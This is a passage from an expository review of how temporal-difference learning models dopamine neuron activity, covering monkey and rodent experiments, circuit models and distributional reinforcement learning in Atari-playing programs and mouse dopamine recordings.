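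TD learning also explains why dopamine neurons are quiet while the monkey waits for the reward, which had counted against the idea that they signal expectation. The error depends on changes in value. During the wait, the value is high but steady, so the error is zero and the neurons should fire at their background rate. The expectation can be stored in the strengths of connections elsewhere, so no dopamine neuron has to stay active to maintain it.

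In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013), Montague recalled that "somehow we tripped and guessed a basically correct setting" for the changes in dopamine activity. He also recalled that the first paper on the monkey data was rejected seven times before it appeared in 1996.

### Three models

In 1995, James Houk, James Adams and Barto published a model that used anatomy to match the critic and the actor of the pole-balancing system to parts of the basal ganglia. The striatum contains small islands of tissue called striosomes, surrounded by a larger region called the matrix. Cells in the striosomes connect to dopamine neurons, so Houk and colleagues assigned the role of critic to the striosomes and the role of actor to the matrix.

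Computing a TD error also requires a subtraction. Houk and colleagues proposed that the striosomes' prediction reaches the dopamine neurons by two routes, a quick one that excites them and a slower, longer-lasting one that inhibits them. When a cue appears, the excitation arrives first and causes a burst. The inhibition then cancels the burst that the expected juice would otherwise cause.

Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, were less specific about anatomy and concentrated on the arithmetic. A single unit called P stands for the dopamine neurons. It receives a signal for reward, r, and a signal for the change in predicted value, and its output is

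δ(t) = r(t) + V(t) − V(t−1)

This is the TD error with no discounting. P sends the result everywhere at once, and each connection that was active a moment earlier changes in proportion to δ.

In the main simulation, a light comes on at step 41 and juice arrives at step 54. Over about 60 trials, the large error moves from the juice to the light, and on trials without juice, the output dips at step 54. In the middle of training, the error is spread thinly over the steps between the light and the juice. Montague and colleagues suggested that this was why an experimenter might see a burst at the juice, and later a burst at the light, without ever seeing one in between.

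They also simulated the two-light tasks. When the second light always came ten steps after the first, P stopped responding to it. When the delay varied at random between nine and eleven steps, P kept responding, because no prediction could be right every time. This reproduces the contrast between 3 of 35 neurons and 36 of 73. The contrast is harder to explain by saying that dopamine neurons respond to important stimuli, because the second light, the trigger, told the monkey when to move in both tasks.

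The most famous statement of the match is a review article with no new recordings, *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. In it, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) wrote that to use a TD error, a brain would need a measure of reward, a signal for how the prediction is changing, a place to add the two, and a way to deliver the sum to the connections that store the predictions. They argued that dopamine neurons could meet these requirements. But their model assumes that the change in prediction reaches the dopamine neurons ready-made from the cortex, so it does not explain how the brain subtracts one prediction from the next.

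The 1997 article reports that 55 to 80 percent of dopamine neurons show each of these responses. That roughly matches the food-box experiments (55, 77 and 84 percent) but not the 1993 tasks, in which a quarter of the neurons responded to juice during learning and 44 percent responded to the instruction light afterward. The monkeys in those tasks already knew from earlier training that pressing a lever brings juice, so they may have half expected it from the start. That could explain why so few neurons responded to juice, but not why many ignored the light. Dudhabhate and Costa see the neurons that did not respond as an early sign that dopamine neurons are not all alike.

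Schultz and colleagues also reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons respond to new stimuli for the first few presentations, whether or not a reward follows, but the simple model has no term for novelty.

### A separate state for every moment

The most striking result is the pause when the expected juice doesn't arrive, because the neurons fire more slowly at a moment when nothing happens. A program that treated the light as a single input with a single weight could learn that juice follows the light, but not when.

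The modelers therefore represented the light as a long series of inputs, each with its own weight. The first input is active only at one time step after the light appears, the second only at two steps after, and so on. Sutton and Barto had used this scheme in their model of conditioning and called it a complete serial compound. In effect, each time step after the light appears is a separate state with its own value.

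Suppose the juice usually comes at the end of the fourth moment. After training, and without discounting, each of the four moments has a value of 1, and the state after the juice has a value of 0. The errors are then as follows:

| Trial | Light comes on | End of moment 1 | End of moment 2 | End of moment 3 | End of moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice on time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
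| Juice early, at the end of moment 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The second row gives the pause, with the same error of −1 as in the earlier worked example. The learning rule determines the pause's sign and size, but its timing comes from the row of inputs, which the modelers built in as a perfect clock. The pause is therefore weaker evidence for the TD rule than it seems, because any error-correcting rule that used the same clock to learn what to expect at each moment would also get the timing right. The burst at the light is better evidence for TD learning, since a rule that only compares juice with expected juice would not produce one.

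Schultz and colleagues acknowledged this in 1997, writing that "virtually nothing is known" about how the brain represents a stimulus over such periods. But they had good reason to assume some kind of clock, because animals learn when to expect food.

Later recordings showed that the model's clock was too precise. Pauses in dopamine firing can last up to a second, whereas the model gives a sharp dip, and after long delays dopamine neurons still respond somewhat to juice that the animal fully expects. In 2008 Elliot Ludvig, Sutton and James Kehoe replaced the row of inputs with signals that grow weaker and more spread out over time, much as animals judge long intervals less precisely than short ones. With these signals, the TD error shows both the longer pauses and the leftover responses.

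### What was known and what was predicted

The bursts in response to unexpected juice, their transfer to the cue, the pause on error trials and the effect of a variable delay had all been published before the 1996 model. Montague and colleagues say that the monkey data were among the main constraints on their choice of learning rule. Because the model had to reproduce those results, its match with them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

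The modelers had little room to adjust the model, however, because Sutton had published the general method in 1988. They could choose how to represent time and set the learning rate, but the error at a fully predicted reward had to be zero unless they gave up TD learning. One short formula accounted for four different results, which counts in the model's favor even though the results were already known.

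The 1997 article makes two predictions. The first is that when several cues come in a row, the burst will move to the earliest reliable one. The 1993 recordings with a fixed one-second delay had already shown this, with 17 of 35 neurons responding to the first light and 3 to the second. The second prediction is bolder. If a monkey has learned that one light leads to a second light and then to juice, leaving out the second light should cause a pause at the moment it was due, even though the juice is not due yet.

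Montague and colleagues had made a prediction about early juice in their 1996 paper. They trained their program with juice 50 steps after the cue and then moved the juice to 25 steps. The program produced a burst at the new time and a pause at the old time. Its response to the cue also grew temporarily, up to twice its normal size, because the program counted the early juice as an extra drop and still predicted the usual one, so for a while the cue led it to predict two. Montague and colleagues warned that the pause and the growth depended on the details of their clock, while the burst did not.

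### Early juice

Jeffrey Hollerman and Schultz did the experiment with monkeys that chose between two familiar pictures and normally got juice one second after a correct touch. When the researchers delayed the juice by half a second, 9 of 14 neurons paused at the usual time and 8 fired at the new one. When they gave it half a second early, 6 of 8 neurons fired at the new time. These responses all matched the model. But when the juice came early, the neurons' firing did not change at the usual time, whereas the last row of the table shows a pause.

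Eight neurons is a small sample, and a pause is hard to see in a cell that fires only a few times a second. But the same method detected pauses when the juice was late, which makes that explanation for a missing pause less convincing.

Hollerman and Schultz presented their results at a conference in 1996 and published them in full in 1998. The 1997 article mentions the results in an endnote, which says that pauses occurred only when the juice was late. The main text cites the same endnote for the statement that the model accounts for changes in the time of reward, which is true for late juice but only partly true for early juice.

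The monkey knows that each trial brings only one drop, so once it has come there is nothing left to wait for. The program doesn't include this fact. Roland Suri and Schultz built it into the model in 1998 and 1999 by making the reward cancel any remaining prediction, with no error afterward. This removes the pause, but it is rather ad hoc because it adds a special rule for the one case that went wrong.

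In a neater version, the juice changes the state by ending the row of waiting moments and starting another row for the interval between trials, which has a low value. Without discounting, if juice comes at the end of moment 2 and the next state has a value of 0, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. This removes the unwanted pause, but it also removes the burst that Hollerman and Schultz saw. Discounting restores part of the burst. With γ = 0.9, the value of moment 2 is only 0.81, because the juice is normally two steps further off, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.81 = 0.19. On this account, the neurons fire because the monkey got its juice sooner than expected, and the burst should be small if the juice is only slightly early.

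Switching states when the juice arrives also doesn't explain what happens if no juice ever comes. The monkey presumably stops waiting at some point, but no event marks that point. In 2006 Nathaniel Daw, Aaron Courville and David Touretzky proposed a more general fix, in which the animal estimates how likely it is to be in each state from what it has seen and what it knows about the task. The animal becomes practically certain that the wait is over when juice comes early, and gradually more confident of it as time passes without juice.

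The state-based repairs change the state representation but keep the form of the TD error. What the recordings matched in 1997 was therefore a learning rule combined with a guess about states, and the early-juice experiment counted against the guess.

### How independent were the recordings?

The experiments up to 1993 show no sign of influence from TD learning. Schultz's laboratory designed them to study movement, attention and the problems of Parkinson's patients, and explained the results in those terms. The 1993 paper rejected an interpretation close to the one later accepted. Nobody can have shaped these recordings, even unconsciously, to look like a TD error, which is the best reason to take the match seriously.

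The experimenters and theorists did not stay separate for long. By 1995 a chapter by Schultz's group had appeared directly before the one by Houk, Adams and Barto in the same book, and two years later Schultz was writing with the theorists. Hollerman and Schultz framed their experiment as a test of whether dopamine neurons could provide the kind of teaching signal used in TD learning. Results from then on can test the theory, but they no longer count as an independent discovery.

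The match also covers only a narrow range of tasks. A cue followed by food or juice is the standard conditioning experiment, and Schultz and colleagues noted in 1997 that data of this kind had inspired TD learning. The recordings were independent of the algorithm, but the tasks on which the two agreed came from a tradition they shared. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine signals mostly conform to a simple TD model in tasks that such a model can solve, and that the model's limits appear when animals do something more complicated. The monkeys in the food-box and lever experiments had little opportunity to do so.

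## Tests of whether dopamine is a temporal-difference error

A signal can be a reward prediction error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, without being a temporal-difference error. The monkey recordings also did not show that dopamine bursts cause learning, because the bursts might only accompany learning that happens elsewhere. Many later experiments tested for this causal role, but fewer could distinguish a temporal-difference error from a simpler prediction error.

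### Blocking in dopamine neurons

In *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) repeated Kamin's blocking experiment with two monkeys, using pictures and juice instead of noises and shocks. The monkeys first learned that picture A led to juice and picture B led to nothing. The experimenters then added picture X to A and picture Y to B, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y therefore came before juice equally often, but A already predicted the juice, so the juice was a surprise only after B and Y.

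When X and Y later appeared alone, the monkeys licked at the juice spout for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and 0 milliseconds after X. Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 responded only to Y, none only to X, 16 to both and 30 to neither. If dopamine neurons came to respond to any picture that often preceded juice, they would have responded equally to X and Y, so the result counts against learning by simple pairing.

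The responses to the juice also fit a prediction error. Early in the second stage, 19 of 38 neurons fired when juice followed B and Y, but only 9 did when it followed A and X. In the final test, when no juice came, 30 of the 85 neurons paused after Y and one paused after X.

The 16 neurons that responded to both pictures fit the prediction-error account less well. Thirteen of them had already responded to picture B before it was followed by juice, and Waelti and colleagues think these responses generalized from the pictures that did predict juice.

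The experiment is also relevant to theories in which any surprise, good or bad, makes an animal pay more attention to a cue. In these theories, attention depends on the size of the error, regardless of its sign. Dopamine neurons fire more after a good surprise and less after a bad one, which fits the signed error of Rescorla and Wagner better.

This is stronger evidence than the match of 1996 and 1997, because the theory predicted the result before the experimenters made the recordings. But it supports prediction errors in general rather than temporal-difference errors in particular, since the Rescorla–Wagner rule also explains blocking. The experimenters also tested only the roughly 75 to 80 percent of dopamine neurons that fired in response to unannounced juice, so they left out some that might not have fit.

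### The size of the error

Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, tested whether the size of the bursts also matches the prediction error. Two monkeys had to learn by trial and error when to move their eyes to a target. In each four-second trial, moving during a hidden time window earned 0.20 to 0.28 milliliters of water, and later movements within the window earned more. The window shifted without warning about every 100 trials, so the monkeys often got more or less water than they had recently.

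Bayer and Glimcher did not assume a particular learning rule. They looked for the weights β that best predicted a neuron's firing rate from the current reward R₀ and the ten rewards before it:

firing rate = β₀R₀ + β₁R₁ + … + β₁₀R₁₀

A neuron that simply responded to reward would have a positive β₀ and zeros for the rest. A neuron that compared each reward with the previous one would have β₁ = −β₀ and zeros after that. An animal that corrects its expectation by V ← V + α(R − V) would produce a different pattern, in which every past reward counts against the current one, but older rewards count less. With α = 0.7, the prediction error is

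R₀ − 0.7R₁ − 0.21R₂ − 0.063R₃ − …

The weights followed this pattern, and a learning rate of 0.7 gave the best fit. Past and present rewards significantly affected the firing of 44 of the 50 neurons, although they explained only 29 percent of the variation on average.

The fit broke down when the monkeys got much less than they expected. The neurons then stopped firing for the 150 milliseconds in which Bayer and Glimcher counted impulses, however large the shortfall. At rest the neurons fired about 5.3 times a second, which is less than one impulse in 150 milliseconds, so the rate could fall almost no further. Unexpected water raised it to about 26 a second. The TD rule needs negative errors as much as positive ones, and Bayer and Glimcher suggested that another chemical, serotonin, might carry the negative ones.

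They also urged caution, because most of their negative errors came from trials with no water at all, and because the neurons might signal the size of a negative error through something other than the number of impulses in a fixed period. In 2007 Bayer, Brian Lau and Glimcher reported that pauses in firing last longer after larger negative errors, which makes a separate system for them less necessary.

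One result fits TD learning less well. The neurons also fired at the tone that started each trial, but the size of this burst did not vary with recent rewards. Under TD learning, the burst should have been bigger when the monkey had recently received a lot of water, because the tone then predicted more water. Bayer and Glimcher attribute this to the regular timing of the trials, which made each tone itself predictable.

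The monkeys also made little use of the error signal, since its size after one trial did not predict how they changed their timing on the next. They followed a simple strategy of searching toward the middle of the interval whenever they got no reward, but their dopamine neurons still computed errors.

### Making errors with light

To test whether dopamine bursts cause learning, experimenters have to produce the bursts themselves. With optogenetics, they can genetically modify chosen neurons to respond to light, then switch those neurons on or off through an optical fiber in the brain.

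Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics in 2013 to prevent blocking in rats. The rats first learned that one cue predicted a reward. The experimenters then added a second cue, which the rats would normally have ignored, and stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area as the reward arrived. Later the rats responded to the second cue too. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, interpret the stimulation as restoring the error that a fully expected reward no longer produces.

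The result is hard to explain if dopamine is only a by-product of learning. It has also held up well enough that other researchers routinely use the procedure to check their equipment. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, for example, used it to test whether one second of stimulation at 20 pulses a second was effective.

But the stimulation might have acted as an extra reward rather than as an error. Kamin's rats learned about the light when the shock became stronger, and a bigger reward undoes blocking in the same way. Ronald Keiflin and colleagues gave some animals a larger reward and others dopamine stimulation, and both groups learned about the added cue. The reward r is one term of the TD error δ, so raising either has the same immediate effect, and this kind of experiment cannot show which of them the stimulation changed.

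Switching dopamine neurons off works in the opposite direction. Chun Yun Chang and colleagues taught rats that each of two cues led to three food pellets. Rats that see both cues together should expect six pellets, and six is what they got, so there was no error. The experimenters then silenced the dopamine neurons while the rats ate the last three pellets. Later the rats responded less to one of the cues, as though the meal had disappointed them. (The other cue also appeared by itself with its usual three pellets, which reminded the rats of its value.)

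Nathan Parker and colleagues found a similar effect on choices. When they silenced a mouse's dopamine neurons just as it learned the result of pressing a lever, the mouse became less likely to choose that lever again. Starkweather and Uchida describe another experiment in which light could shift later choices in either direction, but only if it came at the outcome and not before. These results show that a lack of dopamine can cause learning, as a burst can, which Bayer and Glimcher's data had left in doubt. But the effects occurred at the moment of reward, where TD learning and the Rescorla–Wagner rule make largely the same predictions.

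### Error or value at the cue

In TD learning, the dopamine burst at a trained cue is a prediction error. A rival view is that the burst signals value, meaning the expected reward itself. Under both views, a cue that predicts more reward should produce a bigger burst.

Etienne Maes and colleagues separated them in 2020 by silencing dopamine neurons at the start of a cue. Their rats had learned that cue A led to a reward. The researchers then presented A for several seconds, a new cue for several more, and then the reward. Normally, A would block the rats from learning about the new cue.

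If the burst at A carries the prediction of reward, then without the burst the reward should be surprising, and the rat should learn about the new cue. If the burst is an error, it can change the value only of what came before A. The value of A itself is stored in the connections between neurons, so the rat should still expect the reward and blocking should still occur, which is what happened.

Maes and colleagues also showed that the light was strong enough to affect learning, which a null result alone could not establish. They used second-order conditioning, in which a new cue comes before A and no reward follows, as with Pavlov's black square and metronome. TD learning requires the burst at A here, because it is the error that drives learning about the new cue. Silencing the neurons at the start of A prevented this learning.

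Starkweather and Uchida point out a weakness in the blocking test. If dopamine did carry value, the signal might have recovered as soon as the light went off, in time for A to block the new cue. The experimenters did not record from the dopamine neurons, so they could not check. Still, the value and TD-error accounts made different predictions before the experiment, and the results favored the TD error.

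### Dopamine ramps

In 2013 Mark Howe and colleagues reported that dopamine in the striatum rose steadily as rats ran through a maze toward a reward they fully expected. TD learning in its usual form does not predict these slow rises, known as ramps, because nothing surprising happens along the way.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 gives places three, two and one steps away values of about 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9. The value rises as the rat gets closer, but the error on moving from the first place to the second is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.73, or about 0, and the error on the next step is also about 0. So dopamine in the maze looked more like value than like an error. Some researchers took it to represent motivation, which would also increase as the rat neared the goal.

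Samuel Gershman replied in 2014 that TD errors can produce a ramp if value rises steeply enough near the goal. For example, if the values of successive places are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, with no discounting, the errors are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Dudhabhate and Costa call this a straightforward change to the classical model.

But learning should remove these errors. Each positive error raises the value of the place before it, until all the places have the right values and the ramp disappears. The ramp can last only if something stops the learner from reaching those values. Gershman proposed that the state representation does this, because the animal estimates value from its distance to the goal using a formula that cannot fit the correct values exactly. That may be true, but he added the assumption after the ramps had been found, so the ramps alone gave it little support.

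HyungGoo Kim and colleagues devised a better test in 2020. They showed mice a virtual corridor with a reward at the end and sometimes moved them instantly to a point farther along. If dopamine signals value, it should jump to the level for the new position and keep rising from there. Kim and colleagues instead saw a brief burst, as expected if dopamine signals the change in value, because value changes rapidly only at the moment of the move.

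The teleport experiment is strong evidence against reading these ramps as plain value. It does not explain why the animal's estimates keep rising so steeply after long training, and Dudhabhate and Costa write that the meaning of ramps is still debated.

### The backward shift

TD learning also predicts that, over many trials, the error should move gradually backward in time from the reward to the cue. For years, experimenters saw the dopamine response shrink at the reward and grow at the cue, but they did not see it move through the interval between them.

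The failure to see the dopamine response move gradually back from the reward to the cue did not refute TD learning, because the error might be spread too thinly to detect, as Montague and colleagues had suggested. In 2005 Wei-Xing Pan and colleagues found no such movement in rats and proposed that each error corrects many earlier predictions at once, as it does in Sutton's method when λ is close to 1. An error at the reward can then directly update the prediction at the cue. These explanations were reasonable, but they meant that either result was compatible with TD learning.

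Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues found the gradual shift in 2022. They trained mice new to such tasks to associate an odor with delayed water. As the mice learned, the dopamine response moved from the time of the water back toward the odor. According to Medical Xpress' *Study draws new link between dopamine-based reward learning and machine learning*, this happened both in the activity of dopamine neurons and in dopamine release in the lower part of the striatum. It also happened in experienced mice learning new associations, but faster, which may be one reason earlier experimenters missed it.

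The shift is evidence against any rule in which the response to the cue simply grows while the response to the reward fades. The Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't divide a trial into moments, so it can't produce an error that moves through the trial. In Harvard MCB's *Uchida Lab Connects Machine Learning Theory to Biological Brains*, the researchers present their results as evidence that rodent brains use TD learning. Kim's teleport experiment also came from Naoshige Uchida's Harvard laboratory, so the tests most specific to temporal differences come largely from one group.

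### How dopamine neurons could compute the difference

The models of the 1990s did not establish how the brain subtracts one prediction from the next. Houk, Adams and Barto proposed that the striatum does this through quick excitation and slower inhibition, but they had no direct test of the proposal.

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, tested a version of this idea in mice. They studied the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, and the dopamine neurons that connect to it. The striatum has two main types of cells, called D1 and D2 neurons after the dopamine receptors they carry. The researchers suspected that the striatum stores the predictions and that dopamine neurons respond to changes in its activity.

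The researchers began by removing the natural reward, because water or food triggers learning in many parts of the brain. They presented an odor and, on 75 percent of trials, followed it with light that stimulated dopamine fibers on one side of the nucleus accumbens. They adjusted the light to release about as much dopamine there as a drop of water did.

Over days of training, five mice developed the familiar signs of a TD error. Their dopamine rose at the odor, dipped when the expected stimulation did not come, and rose less at expected than at unexpected stimulation. Three control mice whose neurons were not sensitive to light did not show these changes. An earlier report by Luke Coddington and colleagues had not found such changes.

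The effects were very small. The responses to the odor and to missing stimulation were about 5 percent as large as the response to unexpected water, and expectation reduced the response to the stimulation by only 12 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that they stimulated too small an area, or that a real reward supplies something the light did not. The timing of the dip also did not closely match the timing of the stimulation. In a second group of mice, the stimulation came half a second later, but the lowest point of the dip came about 1.4 seconds later.

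The training also changed activity in the striatum, where D1 neurons became more active after the odor that predicted stimulation but D2 neurons did not. The D1 neurons did not respond to the dopamine itself, so their activity was more like a prediction of reward than a response to it. The evidence that the two cell types differ is rather weak, with seven mice in one group, six in the other, and a p-value of 0.047.

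### Seven patterns of stimulation

The central experiment reversed the direction. Campbell and colleagues stimulated the D1 neurons and measured what the dopamine neurons did. These mice had not learned to associate anything with the stimulation. The researchers used seven patterns of light pulses, chosen because a TD error would look different from a copy of the input:

| Stimulation of D1 neurons | Dopamine response |
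|---|---|
| Steady, 20 pulses a second, for 1 second or for 2 seconds (two patterns) | A burst at the start and a dip at the end |
| Rising from 0 to 40 pulses a second | Little response during the rise, then a large dip when it stopped |
| Falling from 40 to 0 pulses a second | A large burst at the start, then a long period below the resting level |
| Steady for 3 seconds, at 5, 10 or 20 pulses a second (three patterns) | Larger bursts and dips at higher rates, with dopamine below the resting level in between |

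The D1 neurons followed the light closely, but dopamine mostly reflected changes in their signal. If dopamine neurons had simply passed the signal on, dopamine would have stayed high throughout the three-second patterns and climbed during the rising one.

The researchers summarized this behavior with a filter describing how the dopamine neurons would respond to a single brief pulse from the D1 neurons. The response has a fast positive part followed by a slower negative part. When the input continues, the effects of many pulses add up. The most recent pulses raise the dopamine neurons' activity and slightly older ones lower it, so the net effect is roughly the current input minus the input a moment earlier.

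If the input is value, this is the TD error without the reward term, γV(next) − V(current). A simple version uses steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.94 per step. Suppose the D1 neurons switch on at step 2 and off at step 5:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 activity (value) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.94 × activity now − activity one step before | 0 | 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1 |

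The burst at step 2 is the response to a cue, and the drop at step 5 is the pause when an expected reward does not come. If a reward of 1 arrives at step 5, it cancels the drop and the error is 0. Dopamine neurons can therefore give all three classic responses if the D1 neurons switch on at the cue and off when the reward is due.

The small negative numbers at steps 3 and 4 come from discounting. If a reward is getting closer, its value should rise a little at every step. When value stays level instead, things are going slightly worse than expected, and the error is a little below zero. In continuous time, the formula is

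δ = rate of change of V + ln(γ) × V

With γ = 1, the logarithm is 0 and only the rate of change remains. If γ is below 1, the logarithm is negative, so steady input should hold dopamine below its resting level, and stronger input should lower it further. Both effects appeared with the three-second patterns.

To test the filter, the researchers predicted each of seven patterns after fitting the filter to the other six. The filter explained 81 percent of the variation in dopamine release in two mice and 69 percent of the variation in the average firing of 55 dopamine neurons. A model that took no difference did worse, as did one that allowed only the rate of change. Models that took further differences did no better than the filter. Results were similar in thirteen more mice tested with four of the patterns.

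### The fitted discount factor

The balance between the positive and negative parts of the filter determines γ. For the 55 dopamine neurons, the estimate was 0.53 per second, so a reward loses nearly half its value with each second of delay. A reward five seconds away would keep about 4 percent of its value.

Campbell and colleagues compare this with an estimate of 0.56 that Paul Masset and colleagues obtained from mice in an ordinary reward task. The two estimates are strikingly close, but Margarida Sousa and colleagues arrived at about 0.9, which would leave a reward five seconds away with 59 percent of its value. Dopamine neurons also differ from one another in their discount factors. Campbell and colleagues did not measure how patient their own mice were. The hypothesis that the circuit sets an animal's preference for immediate rewards is therefore attractive, but the match with Masset's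 estimate is so far almost the only evidence for it.

### Untrained mice and natural rewards

Because the mice had not been trained on the stimulation patterns, they could not have learned this response, so the wiring must already do the subtraction. Most D1 neurons directly inhibit other cells, yet stimulating D1 neurons made the dopamine neurons fire within about a tenth of a second. The researchers think the D1 neurons first silence other cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons, and then inhibit the dopamine neurons through a slower route. They have not identified the cells responsible. The general scheme resembles the one Houk, Adams and Barto had proposed.

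This filter is relevant to TD learning because its input behaves like a prediction of reward and its output can drive learning. Its shape alone is not a sign of TD learning, since many circuits in the nervous system respond mainly to change. A dip is timed correctly only if the D1 neurons stop firing at the right moment, and the filter does not explain how they learn when to stop.

Campbell and colleagues tested whether the nucleus accumbens plays this role with natural rewards. They trained six mice to expect water after an odor and then silenced the area with the drug muscimol. The dopamine neurons responded less to the odor and more to the expected water, but their response to unexpected water did not change significantly. This should happen if the drug removes part of the prediction. But the dip when water failed to come should also have shrunk, and it did not change significantly. The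 drug may have left some of the prediction intact, since other areas can contribute to it.

Stimulating D1 neurons in two upper parts of the striatum produced filters of the same general shape, so the arrangement is not limited to the nucleus accumbens.

The main limitation is that the experiments were artificial. Light makes many D1 neurons fire together in patterns that may never occur in a mouse looking for food. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, quotes several outside researchers. Costa said that the work would be more convincing if the stimulation changed the animals' choices as well as their facial movements. Costa also said that other brain areas could still have contributed because the mice were awake. Vijay Namboodiri said that the results do not completely rule out a rival model, in which dopamine helps animals learn what causes what. The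 study was available only as a preprint when Mesa reported on it in June 2026. Uchida told Mesa that his group does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine.

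## Distributional reinforcement learning, found in machines before brains

In standard TD learning, the value of a state is an average, so a cue that always brings 5 drops of juice has the same value as one that brings 0 or 10 drops with equal chance. Distributional reinforcement learning distinguishes the two cues by learning how likely each possible future reward is. Engineers showed in 2017 that this improves learning. In 2020, researchers who knew the algorithm reported evidence of something similar in the dopamine neurons of mice.

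### From averages to distributions

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that actually follow a state on one occasion, and the value is the average return. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning the distribution of returns, Z, from a version of the Bellman equation without the averages:

Z(current) = r + γZ(next)

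Here the equals sign means the two sides have the same distribution. The program takes the possible returns from the next state, multiplies each by γ and adds the reward it has just received.

Mathematicians had studied distributions of returns since at least 1973, and engineers had used them for special purposes, such as making a program avoid risk. Bellemare and colleagues argued that learning the distribution would help even a program that chose the action with the highest average return.

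They tested the idea on the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learns to play Atari video games. DQN estimates one value for each action. The new version, C51, instead assigns a probability to each of 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10.

A few months later, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed the arrangement with QR-DQN, a program that fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. For each action, it makes 200 equally probable predictions of the return and moves them up or down as it learns, so nobody has to specify beforehand how large the returns can get. It adjusts the predictions by quantile regression, a method from statistics that economists used more than computer scientists did.

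Both papers compare programs on 57 games, giving each program's best score as a percentage of a human player's:

| Program | Mean score | Median score | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 24 |
| Best earlier combination of improvements to DQN | 592% | 172% | 39 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 40 |
| QR-DQN | 915% | 211% | 41 |

The means depend heavily on a few games. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1010 percent for C51, then corrected it to 701 percent because the program had played the game Atlantis past the usual 30-minute limit. Even the corrected Atlantis score was 5,199 percent of the human's. C51's median was only slightly higher than that of the best earlier combination of improvements. But C51 used none of those improvements, and its median was more than double that of the plain DQN it started from. On about a tenth of the games, every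 program still scored less than 10 percent of what the human did.

Oddly, learning a distribution helps a program that then chooses actions using only the average. Bellemare and colleagues offered several possible reasons without settling on one. In Space Invaders, for example, firing too early could lose the game. C51 represented losing soon and surviving as separate outcomes, whereas their average is a return that never occurs.

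*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020), which reported the results in mice, also tested one explanation for why distributional learning helps neural networks, which is that the extra predictions mainly make a network learn more about its inputs. The network had to predict the reward that followed a picture of a bird or a dog. Birds always brought +1, while dogs brought −1 or +3 with equal chance. Both average +1, so a network that predicts only averages does not need to tell the animals apart. The distributional network did learn to tell them apart, and it adjusted much faster when the rule changed so that dogs always brought +3. Its advantage shrank greatly if the researchers switched to pictures of airplanes and ships when they changed the rule.

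### Unequal weights for positive and negative errors

A whole distribution sounds like a lot for neurons to learn, but a small change to TD learning is enough. Suppose many units learn from the same rewards, each with its own prediction V. Each unit gives a share τ (tau) of its weight to positive errors and the remaining 1 − τ to negative ones:

V ← V + ατδ, if δ is positive

V ← V + α(1 − τ)δ, if δ is negative

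If τ is 0.5, both kinds of error count equally and the unit learns the average, as in ordinary TD learning.

Now let the reward be 0 or 10 with equal chance. A reward of 10 pushes the prediction up and a reward of 0 pushes it down. The prediction settles where the two pushes balance on average:

½ × τ × (10 − V) = ½ × (1 − τ) × V

Multiplying out gives 10τ − τV = V − τV, so V = 10τ. Units with τ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 therefore settle at 2, 5 and 8. The first unit is pessimistic because a negative error moves it four times as far as a positive error of the same size. The third is optimistic because this ratio is reversed.

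| Unit | Prediction | Error if the reward is 0 | Error if the reward is 5 | Error if the reward is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.2 | 2 | −2 | +3 | +8 |
| τ = 0.5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| τ = 0.8 | 8 | −8 | −3 | +2 |

If an experimenter now gives a reward of 5, the pessimistic unit has a positive prediction error and the optimistic unit has a negative one. Units that shared a single prediction could not have errors of opposite sign. The three predictions also distinguish the gamble from a certain reward of 5, because all three units would learn to predict 5 if the reward were certain.

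Statisticians call these predictions expectiles. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a 1987 econometric method by Whitney Newey and James Powell. The paper also shows that the same balance describes people in a 1991 economic theory of choice, who give disappointments more weight than pleasant surprises.

The basic quantile method differs in that its corrections depend only on whether the error is positive or negative. A unit with τ = 0.75 therefore settles on a prediction higher than three quarters of the returns. Dabney and colleagues used expectiles to model the brain because dopamine neurons are unlikely to respond equally to large and small errors.

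For rewards that come later, each unit compares its prediction with one drawn at random from all the units' predictions for the next state:

δᵢ = r + γVⱼ(next) − Vᵢ(current)

Here i is the learning unit and j is the unit whose prediction it drew. The random draw passes the spread of possible returns back to earlier states.

### Reversal points in mice

For their main tests, Dabney and colleagues reanalyzed recordings that Neir Eshel and others in Uchida's Harvard laboratory had published in 2015 and 2016, before C51 existed. In one experiment, six mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microliters, in random order. Eshel and colleagues had concluded that dopamine neurons share a common response function, meaning that each neuron's responses are a scaled copy of the average neuron's.

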